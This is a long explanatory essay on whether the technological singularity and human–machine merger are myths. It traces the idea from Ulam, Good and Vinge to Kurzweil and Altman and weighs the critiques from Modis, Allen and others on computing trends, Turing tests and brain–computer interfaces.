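# Is the Singularity a Myth? Sceptics, Proponents and the Promise of Human–Machine Merger

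## What do "the singularity" and "merging with machines" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological change, especially in artificial intelligence (AI), becomes too fast and too deep for people to foresee or control. In the best-known version, which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil has promoted in a series of books, people then merge with machines by linking their brains to computers, replacing brain tissue with artificial parts, or moving their minds into software. Supporters consider this a reasonable forecast from present trends. Critics call it a myth, by which some mean a false belief and others mean a story that gives a community its hopes, whether or not it is true.

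The forecast contains two independent claims. Machines could surpass every human thinker without anyone merging with them, and people could in principle connect their brains to computers without runaway progress in AI. The history of the word "singularity" shows how the two claims became linked.

### Where the word comes from

The first known use of "singularity" in connection with technological progress comes second-hand from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and colleague, Ulam recalled a conversation about how the ever faster progress of technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. The remark directly follows von Neumann's worry that civilisation might one day stop caring about abstract science, and it doesn't mention superhuman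 machines or merging with them.

The idea of machines that design better machines came from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1962) imagined starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money, one could probably build the equivalent of a baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. One could then educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper machine. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument its standard form. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, if it were "docile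 enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only average intelligence would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable, though he offered no calculation, that the same machine could be made ultraintelligent at double the cost.

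The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied von Neumann's word to Good's machine. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reasoned by analogy with animals, which adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, whereas humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials faster still would outpace humans roughly as much as humans have outpaced animals. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and he thought von Neumann had still had ordinary progress in mind. This intelligence might be a computer's, but Vinge's other routes to it included very intimate links between people and machines.

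Kurzweil then gradually made the merger part of his definition of the singularity. His 2005 book *The Singularity is Near* defines the singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed", without mentioning a merger. His magazine article *Reinventing humanity* (2006) gives a similar definition, then describes a "merger of man and machine" together with a sudden explosion in machine intelligence. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil expects nanotechnology to extend the brain with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud", and writes that this event is what he means by the singularity. An AI that surpassed every living scientist would therefore meet Vinge's definition but not, on its own, Kurzweil's latest one.

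### Three ideas under one name

The word has other senses too. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine, including the moment when progress stops accelerating and starts to slow, which is nearly the reverse of the usual meaning. He found three major groups, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had also distinguished in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

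Accelerating change is the claim that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in the coming decades. The strong form adds that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, from which forecasters can predict when a given technology will arrive. Yudkowsky lists Kurzweil among its advocates. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, which he described as part of one exponential with no decisive tipping point. His remark also fits the accelerating change view.

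The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Good. Intelligence has always produced technology, and if technology starts to produce greater intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. Yudkowsky compares the strong form to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, the improvements multiply until they reach physical limits. The intelligence that improves could be human or artificial. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a group of people with computer links in their brains, who use their improved minds to design the next generation of links.

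The horizon is Vinge's idea that prediction fails once there are minds greater than ours. In its strong form, this means the future after that point is wholly unpredictable, because you would have to be as clever as such a mind to know what it would do, just as you would have to play chess as well as IBM's computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. The chess example does not fully support this, since a spectator who cannot guess a single move may still know who will win.

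Yudkowsky complained that people mix the three views together. The modest versions support one another, but the strong versions conflict. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, past the arrival of superhuman AI. The horizon view holds that nobody can see that far ahead, and the explosion view holds that progress will have departed from Moore's law long before then.

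In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) held that seeing past the horizon is difficult but that people can still draw sensible inferences about what lies beyond it. In the 2024 book he adds that humans will improve their own cognition quickly enough to adapt. The merger is therefore how people keep up with what is happening in his scheme, a role it does not have in Good's.

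### Why nothing has to become infinite

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at x = 0, often because its value goes to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account of Kurzweil's forecasts, traces the name to this meaning and treats the rate of progress as the function. But exponential growth, the kind Kurzweil relies on, is finite at every date.

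A quantity grows exponentially if it doubles in equal stretches of time. To reach infinity by a fixed date the doublings must themselves speed up. The essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was* gives an example of the second kind, a population of 100 million in AD 1 whose doubling time keeps halving. Here it is beside ordinary exponential growth, with dates rounded:

| Population | Year reached if every doubling takes 1,000 years | Year reached if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
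|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 1000 | 1000 |
| 400 million | 2000 | 1500 |
| 800 million | 3000 | 1750 |
| 1.6 billion | 4000 | 1875 |
| 102.4 billion | 10,000 | 1998 |
| Infinite | never | 2000 |

The last column works because 1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on forever adds up to 2,000. The numbers in the middle column become enormous but always remain finite.

In symbols, suppose a quantity A, starting from A₀, grows at the rate kAʳ. If r = 1, then A = A₀eᵏᵗ, which is finite at every time t. If r = 2, then A = A₀/(1 − kA₀t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1/(kA₀). Any r above 1 gives a finite date at which A becomes infinite. But Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can be faster than any exponential without having such a date. If A grows at a rate proportional to A log A, it rises as an exponential of an exponential but is still finite at every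 time.

The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten, a singularity sceptic, overstated his case in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* when he wrote that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected beneath the post that the growth rate of the human population had climbed over the long run from about 0.001% a year to 1%. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster fitted a curve to the population record and found that it reached infinity in 2026, on Friday 13 November by his half-joking reckoning. Falling fertility was already breaking the trend when *singularity as phase transition* (2011) discussed it. Such curves can fit well for centuries, but the infinity at the end is best read as a sign that something the model leaves out will take over first.

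Hardly anyone in the debate expects progress to become literally infinite. Sandberg doubts that any serious writer does, and regrets that the name "singularity" has led people to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical. Kurzweil compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which outsiders cannot easily see past even though densities there are finite. The objection that progress cannot become infinite therefore does not refute his forecast.

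The metaphor has a weakness, though. Kurzweil concedes that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, so its shape doesn't mark any moment as special. His example is the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three more doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million and changed the world. Where the singularity falls on the curve is therefore a judgement about consequences, which needs a separate argument.

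### Transhumanism

Much of the hope for a merger comes from transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and restricted intelligence through technology. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay, which proposed that humanity as a whole could transcend itself yet remain human. Around 1990 the philosopher Max More and his fellow Extropians, a circle that formed around the magazine *Extropy*, went further and redefined transhumanism as a class of philosophies that guide people towards a posthuman condition. A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made from one, that has changed too much to count as human. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to get the subject taken seriously in science and public policy. Transhumanists need not believe in a singularity, since they can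 want longer lives and better memories without expecting a runaway. Good's argument for the runaway also doesn't require anyone to change their body.

### What merging would involve

In the loosest sense, people merged with computers long ago. Good expected the best intellectual work to come from humans and machines in a close "symbiotic" relationship until an ultraintelligent machine existed. He cited a 1946 suggestion that a mathematician might use a computer as rough paper. Nobody disputes this kind of merger, so the argument is about three more drastic kinds.

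A brain–computer interface (BCI) links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. To read signals, electrodes pick up the electrical activity of neurons, and software learns which patterns go with which intention, such as moving a cursor to the left. To send signals, the device stimulates neurons in a way the brain can learn to interpret. Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but it would need an enormous number of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast channel to the existing senses would be much harder still. With an ordinary BCI, the person's thinking still happens in the brain, whereas with Kurzweil's virtual neurons some of it would happen in computers outside the skull.

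Whole-brain emulation, or uploading, would mean running a detailed copy of a particular brain as software. Researchers would have to record that brain finely enough to capture its neurons, their connections and whatever else turns out to matter. They would also need a model of how each part behaves, a computer able to run it, and a real or simulated body to provide sensory input. In 1965, Good guessed that simulating all the neurons in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars each. Kurzweil estimated that recreating the functions of every brain region would take 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Both figures are for a generic brain. A working simulation of one would be a form of AI, but not an upload of a particular person.

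Gradual replacement would approach a similar end in small steps. A surgeon, or more plausibly a swarm of tiny machines, would replace one neuron with a device that responds to the same incoming signals with the same outgoing ones. If the device is good enough, the neighbouring neurons carry on as before and the patient notices nothing. After about 86 billion replacements, no biological neurons would remain, but nobody would have shut down the patient's brain or created a second copy of the patient.

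### What the two sides dispute

Part of the dispute is over whether people can coherently expect to merge with machines themselves. Vinge was drawn to the prospect but had doubts. He argued that a mind that lives indefinitely must keep growing, and he wondered how much kinship it could still feel with the person it started out as. If it would feel none, then a forecast that "we" will merge with machines may describe somebody else. More and better electrodes would not settle this, because it depends on what makes a later being the same person as an earlier one.

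The other part is over whether the merger is a promise that its supporters keep renewing and never deliver. This complaint is old as well. Vinge repeated a jibe from the writer Charles Platt, that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years, and replied by committing to a range of dates. The evidence here is the record of what people predicted, by when, and what then happened. AI and the merger need separate records, because a machine that proves a famous theorem may confirm a forecast about AI without being connected to anyone's brain.

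## Is the goal a human-like machine or an augmented human?

Proponents of the singularity have had at least five endpoints in mind. One is a machine that passes for human. Another is a machine far more intelligent than any human, whether or not it seems human in conversation. The other three are people with much greater mental powers, people who live on as software, and machine descendants that replace humanity. Only the augmented and uploaded people would involve a merger of human and machine. Many proponents hope for more than one of these outcomes, and some switch between them, which exposes them to the complaint that they can never be proved wrong.

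### Passing for human

The usual test for a human-like machine comes from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950). Turing started from a game for three people. An interrogator types questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He proposed this question as a replacement for whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

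Players in Turing's game communicate by typing, so the machine doesn't need a human body. Turing saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh. But the machine must imitate a person's weaknesses. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the respondent waits about 30 seconds before answering 105,621, which is 100 too low. An instant, correct answer would reveal that the respondent was a machine. Turing admitted that the game might therefore be unfair to a machine that thinks very differently from a person. He called this objection very strong, but replied that nobody needs to worry about it if a machine does pass. On his account, then, passing is much stronger evidence that a machine thinks than failing is that it doesn't.

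He also predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on chatbots that imitate particular people, points out that this was a separate prediction, not the test's pass mark.

The forecast came true about 25 years late. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, they picked it as the human 73% of the time. But seeming human is evidently different from being capable, since people took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, a vastly more capable program, only 21% of the time.

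The result of a Turing test depends on the rules and the model. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) removed the time limit and ran the man–woman game as a benchmark, as Turing had described. Only one participant mistook the older GPT-4 for a person. A newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, did much better without a time limit in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which tested it in Finnish in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that Finns would spot it, but of 36 final judgements, 17 were right, 16 wrong and three undecided. Judges who went by the language did worse than chance, often because they took colloquial Finnish for a sign of a human author. Speech is harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly.

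Segersven and Henttonen think the game measures whether a program can pass as a member of a particular social world. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model used the right slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear. If they are right, a machine could pass in every social group without being able to design a better machine, and no intelligence explosion would follow.

### A machine that need not be like us

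Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not require it to resemble people, but he expected the first one to resemble them in some ways. He thought it would probably contain a vast artificial neural network and learn from rewards and punishments, so teaching it would be like teaching a child. It would need ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly and later learn from it. People would probably build it "in [their] own image", but ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

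The likeness is thus a convenience for whoever builds the first machine. Good opened his article by claiming that human survival depends on building his machine early, but a few pages later he allowed that it might make the human race redundant.

### People with better tools

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed that people and computers think together. His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect cannot eat without the tree. He had recorded his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. To compare six experiments on speech, for example, he spent several hours converting their results to a common measure and then saw the answer in seconds. Computers could do the converting, plotting and searching.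 People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, "at least in the early years".

Licklider, one of the founders of the idea that people should couple their minds to computers, did not expect this partnership to last. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he called symbiosis a "fairly long interim". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily important thinking on their own before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. Good also saw the partnership as a stage on the way to something else.

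Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later developed the computer mouse, set no such end date. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) wanted to help people understand and solve complex problems, but did not propose to raise anyone's native intelligence. On his view, intelligence increases in a system made up of a trained person, language, methods and physical tools. To show how much the tools matter, he fastened a pencil to a brick and found that writing became slower, larger and more tiring. He argued that if nobody had ever had a better pencil, people would probably have kept records in a very different form. They would also have developed different concepts, because the effort of calculating and writing out long arguments would have discouraged them from experimenting with new ideas. The test shows only that a bad pencil makes writing harder, and his claims about records and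 concepts are plausible inferences. Engelbart hoped that computers would have the opposite effect to the brick.

Vinge brought machines and augmented people together in one forecast. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might do the same.
- Links between people and computers might become so intimate that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent.
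- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

The last two routes lead to an augmented human. The network route is hard to classify, since the users would be part of the resulting intelligence. Vinge called work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it was already under way, mostly unrecognised by its developers. He wrote that even in 1993 someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

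He expected this approach to be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because humans come with the hardest problems already solved. He had also hoped it would be safer, but he couldn't convince himself that it would be. Amplifying a few individuals might create "a rather sinister elite", and these people would carry instincts for deadly competition that a machine built from scratch might lack.

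In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) took the biological route further, imagining people who repeatedly rewrite their own genetic code until they become superintelligent. This would be an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, but in biological humans without brain implants.

### Uploads and successors

Unlike augmentation, which leaves a living human at the centre, uploading would keep the person and discard the body. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" of merging was to upload our brains into the cloud, and that he would love it. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) reports that Altman has also signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to make uploading possible after death.

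The roboticist Hans Moravec also accepted a future that did not need people. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that intelligent machines would be humanity's offspring, inheriting our culture instead of our genes, and would eventually displace us as children succeed their parents. The same book describes a way for people to join these successors, in which a robot surgeon transfers a patient's mind to a computer bit by bit.

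These two outcomes are similar. Torres, a critic of the whole programme, argues that uploaded people would never age, could share memories directly and would differ so much from biological humans that they would form a new species. Vinge thought the best anyone could ask for was that humans become their own successors. Whether an upload is such a successor or a machine that has replaced a human depends on whether the original person survives the procedure, which is as much a philosophical question as an engineering one.

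### What Altman and Kurzweil want

Altman has described the aim in several ways, and his descriptions matter because his company builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, he saw two possible futures. Humans could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or they could work out what a successful merge looks like. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Altman preferred the merge because he expected conflict between two species that both want to dominate the planet, and he wanted everyone on one team.

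He defined a merge loosely. It could mean electrodes in the brain, or that we all become "really close friends with a chatbot". He thought it had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. These examples fit poorly with his reason for wanting a merge. A person and a chatbot can be close friends and still have different goals, and an app that its user cannot resist is hardly on the same team as the user.

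According to Torres, Altman wrote on 1 May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people", and "not entities to replace them". Torres regards this as an attempt to calm people who fear for their jobs, and finds it hard to reconcile with Altman's earlier statements. The post fits one half of the 2017 essay, since a successful merge would not replace anybody, but it does not fit the essay's prediction that we will be the first species to design our own descendants, because a descendant is not a tool. The essay is also mainly a forecast for the species, while the post is a statement of what one company intends.

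Altman is also pursuing a literal merger. In *Investing in Merge Labs*, OpenAI announced its support for a start-up working on high-bandwidth brain–computer interfaces and named him as a co-founder in a personal capacity. The start-up launched with $252 million, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*.

If Kurzweil is right, the choice between machines and augmented humans is a false one, because every advance in AI is already an advance in human powers. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he said that AI "did not come from Mars". People put language and purpose into a machine, and he called this "a way of us expanding who we are".

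But people made all their other artefacts too. If human origin were enough, Moravec's machines would count as an expansion of humanity even after the last human had died, and the argument would erase the difference that worries people, between extending humans and replacing them. Engelbart had a better reason for counting tools as part of the thinker, which is that the person and the tools do the work together. That reason does not apply to every system. Licklider had already noticed some in which the human operators handled only the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. He called these "humanly extended machines" and refused to call them symbiotic.

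### Can a goal with so many forms fail?

A sceptic can now object that no result seems to count against the forecast. Proponents could say the singularity has arrived if AI surpasses people, or if AI disappoints but implants work. If neither happens, they could still cite people's attachment to their phones as evidence that the merge has begun.

The computer scientist Amnon Eden spent years collecting arguments for and against the singularity. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) recalls that early on it was unclear what critics of the idea were attacking. Accounts disagreed about its causes, its timescale, whether it was an event or a period, and whether the superintelligence would be a machine or a posthuman. He thought this disagreement cast doubt on whether the idea was coherent.

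Vinge gave the number of routes as another reason for confidence, and the argument has some merit. If each of his four routes had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. But Vinge also wrote that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. If that dependence made all three succeed or fail together, there would be only two independent chances, and the chance of at least one success would fall to 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

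In this invented example, adding routes makes it more likely that something superhuman will emerge, but it doesn't change the chance that any particular route will succeed. The chance that people will become superhumanly intelligent by linking their brains to computers is still 20%. The larger figure applies only to the vaguer claim that something superhuman will emerge by at least one of the routes.

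Eden concluded that the idea can be rescued. He found that careful accounts share three features: superintelligence, acceleration, and a discontinuity after which human affairs change fundamentally. They differ on whether machines or humans become superintelligent. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, because he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier ones on a cosmic scale. He can reject one feature and keep the others because each has definite content.

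Others have separated the claims differently. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses "singularity" only for the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's three schools conflict in their strong forms, so they cannot all be right. Sandberg's nine senses of the word can also be considered one at a time. These distinctions mostly concern how fast change comes and whether anyone can foresee it, but they leave open who ends up more intelligent.

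Eden's two scenarios address this question, but they are a little too tidy. He describes the machine scenario as often dystopian and the human one as usually utopian, yet Moravec looked forward to the machines and Vinge was afraid of amplified humans. An upload would also fit both scenarios, since it would be software that started out as a person.

This reply defends the idea well, but it does not excuse a proponent who changes endpoints when one fails to arrive. A proponent can avoid this by saying beforehand what would count for or against each endpoint. The table gives one observation of each kind for every endpoint. "Delivery" here means only that the endpoint has come about, whether or not it is welcome.

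| Endpoint | Would count as delivery | Would not count |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that passes for human | Interrogators who know that one of the two is a machine, and have as long as they like, go wrong as often as in the man–woman game | A chatbot fools a customer who had no reason to suspect one |
| A superhuman machine | One machine outdoes the best people at every kind of intellectual work, including the design of machines | A machine beats every human at chess, or passes Turing's test |
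| An augmented human | Someone with an implant or other aid solves problems beyond any unaided person, and the aid cannot solve them alone | Someone uses a smartphone to look up facts and find the way home |
| An uploaded person | Software that runs on a scan of one brain recalls things its owner knew but never told anyone or wrote down | A chatbot trained on someone's messages fools that person's friends |
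| Machine descendants | Machines build, repair and direct themselves, and would carry on if every human disappeared | Machines do most jobs, but people own them and decide what they do |

Each of these predictions needs a date before it can be proved wrong. Licklider's interim of "10 or 500" years is so loose an estimate that almost no setback could disprove it, while Vinge at least said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

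The upload row is strict because imitation has become easy. According to *Who are you?*, researchers usually judge a model of a particular person by whether it gives the same survey answers as that person or makes the same choices in simple economic games. A good score shows that the model predicts the person well, which it can do without containing anything copied from the person's brain.

Smartphones are the awkward case because they meet some definitions of augmentation. In 1962 Engelbart asked readers to imagine a look-up device that almost everyone could afford and carry, and that could show a paragraph-long definition in under three seconds. Phones do that and more, so they count as augmentation by his definition, which also includes pencils. Licklider wanted a partner that would help work out what the question is, so a phone that only fetches answers would not satisfy him. Vinge set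 a still higher standard, requiring a link between user and machine so close that one could reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent.

A phone that runs a very capable AI is harder to classify. Its owner can produce work that no unaided person could, but if the AI would have done just as well for anybody who typed the same request, the intelligence is the machine's and the case belongs in the second row. Altman's 2017 essay counts phones as part of the merge for nearly the opposite reason, that they control the people who carry them. On all of these readings, a phone owner has not merged with a machine through an implant, a gradual replacement of brain tissue or an upload.

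## Does accelerating technology make a merger likely?

The main argument for expecting people to merge with machines is that technology is accelerating. Kurzweil, who has developed this argument in the most detail, holds that computing keeps getting cheaper, that this will lead to AI as capable as people, and that such AI will help engineers connect brains to computers. Events in 2026 have strengthened the case for the first two steps. The last step depends on neuroscience, medicine and surgery, and Kurzweil has much less evidence that these are speeding up in the same way.

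### Kurzweil's argument

The argument starts from the law of accelerating returns. As Kurzweil states it in *The Singularity is Nearer*, information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. Chip designers, for instance, work on computers that contain the previous generation of chips. In a 2001 essay quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), he concluded that the 21st century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

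Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it approaches its limits. Engineers then switch to another method, which begins its own S-curve. In the 1950s they shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller, and transistors took over. Moore's law covers only the integrated circuits that came later. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he counted four earlier methods of computing that had also improved exponentially.

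Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe a cascade of S-curves that adds up to constant exponential growth. Suppose, for example, that each method makes computing a thousand times cheaper over 15 years, then stops improving just as the next one takes over. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so computing per dollar doubles every 18 months on average. After 60 years and four methods, it has risen a trillionfold, even though each method has levelled off.

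The second step in Kurzweil's argument is from cheap computing to AI. Early AI programs mostly followed rules that people had written by hand, and the rules interfered with one another. A set of n rules has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations that could go wrong, or more than a million for 20 rules. Neural networks avoid this by learning from examples, adjusting the strengths of the connections between simple units until the answers improve. In 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early network with a single layer, told the teenage Kurzweil that more layers would overcome its limits. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without testing the idea. Between 1969 and 2016 computing per dollar rose about 2.8 billion times, and networks with a hundred layers became practical. This history is good evidence for the second step, because the basic idea was available decades before the hardware. Kurzweil expects human-level AI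 by 2029 and self-improving AI in the 2030s.

Kurzweil then wants to merge humans with machines by extending the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does most of our abstract thinking. He describes it as a stack of layers and expects artificial layers in the cloud to allow more abstract thought than people can now imagine. These layers would also be faster, since digital circuits run at several billion cycles per second and neurons at several hundred. Nanobots would connect them to the brain. Miles's *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’* describes these tiny robots as made from strands of DNA and swimming through the brain's capillaries. Superhuman AI would help engineer the interface. Kurzweil expects the artificial part of a person's mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part when the links first work, and millions of times by 2045.

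At this point Kurzweil uses a trend in computing to reach a conclusion about brains and surgery. The earlier steps in his argument concern only the price of computation or software. The historian Henry Adams made a similar leap in the 1900s. Fisher and Severini recount that Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal extraction and eventually applied it to human thought.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity is based only on projected computing power and doesn't depend on progress in connecting brains to machines. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing, each year's purchases would add 10²⁶ calculations per second, about as much as ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each. He expected the yearly addition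 to reach a billion times all human brainpower by the mid-2040s, which he considered large enough to call the singularity.

### How fast is computing getting cheaper?

According to Kurzweil, a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when *The Singularity is Near* came out in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. That is about 13.5 doublings. His data run to 2023, so computing per dollar doubled about every 16 months over those 18 years, the same rate he gives elsewhere.

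If this trend continued from 2023 to 2045, another 16.5 doublings would make computing about 93,000 times cheaper. A millionfold gain requires 20 doublings, which would take until about 2050. But Kurzweil uses his figure of millions to compare the artificial part of a mind with the biological part, so the relevant figure is the cost of the artificial part.

*Halfway to the Singularity*, from Letters from Prometheus, points out that by Kurzweil's own data, $1,000 bought roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2023, about a hundredth of what he had forecast. If that amount doubled every 16 months, $1,000 would buy almost 10¹⁹ in 2045. Kurzweil estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, so a million brains' worth of computing would then cost between $11,000 and $1.1 million. A rich person could afford even the higher figure, so the cost of computing will probably not prevent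 the merger.

Others have measured the trend differently. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), an economist's study of the past century and a half, found that performance per dollar had grown 30 to 35% a year since 1900. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports figures from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for two measures of processor performance. The table converts all these figures into doubling times.

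| Measure of computing per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil, best available machine, 1959–2005 | about 20 months |
| Kurzweil, best available machine, 2005–2023 | about 16 months |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, instructions per second | about 20 months |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, arithmetic on decimal numbers | about 28 months |
| Nordhaus, 20th century | 28 to 32 months |

All of these are very fast, and Kurzweil's figures show some acceleration. But he also traces the trend back to at least the 1880s, which fits poorly with Nordhaus's finding that performance improved perhaps tenfold in the whole century before the Second World War, or one doubling every 30 years. Growth became much faster around the time of the war. This looks more like the result of electronic computing, which happened to have enormous room for improvement, than like a general law.

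### Do exponential trends always level off?

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks that Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, uses the logistic curve, on which growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to what is left to grow:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. Once X has reached a fraction p of the ceiling, the matching exponential is too high by p/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling the error is 15%, which Modis considers large enough for most people to notice.

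He then tries to estimate how much growth is left. For American oil production, world population and transistors per chip, he judges that growth starts to affect society seriously when the quantity reaches 7 to 13% of its ceiling. From there, it can grow to at most about 14 times that size. If computing follows the same pattern, its growth will stop well short of a singularity.

This estimate is the weak part of his argument. A curve that still looks exponential must be well below its ceiling, but the data look the same whether it has reached 10% of that ceiling or a millionth of 1%. Modis rules out the smaller figures with a rule of thumb that nothing matters much to society until it reaches a tenth of its final size. But computers were clearly important by 2005, and computing per dollar has since grown by 11,200 times, not 14.

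In a reply published with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil said he had made the same point about S-curves himself. He expected Moore's law to end and other methods to take over, so he thought progress should be measured in calculations per second per dollar, not transistors per chip. Modis had anticipated this, arguing that a series of S-curves lies within a larger S-curve, which also levels off. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he added that growth slows between one curve and the next. Sandberg and Bostrom did find slower growth in the 1970s and 1980s, but it sped up again afterwards.

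Kurzweil accepts that physics sets a final limit, which he puts trillions of times above the 2012 level. The two men therefore agree that a limit exists but disagree about how high it is. Vinge, who also commented on the chapter, asked the more useful question of how much computing and software superhuman intelligence needs, and whether progress will get that far. Growth can still produce superhuman AI if it levels off late enough.

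Modis had shown that an S-curve fitted the growth of the American economy about three times better than an exponential did. Kurzweil answered that his law does not apply to GDP, car accidents, AIDS cases or nuclear power, because none of these is an information technology. But brain surgery isn't obviously one either, so he needs a separate argument for extending the law to implants.

### Is the brain too complicated?

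Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a different objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that nobody can write the software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress towards that understanding, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their example of a bird. A complete diagram of its anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, since you would also need to know how the parts work together.

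AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* identifies three routes to the software in Allen and Greaves's essay: understanding the brain, copying it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They considered all three unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts objects that they did not measure how fast brain science and AI were progressing or how far each had to go. Without those measurements, slow progress does not show that researchers will miss a particular date.

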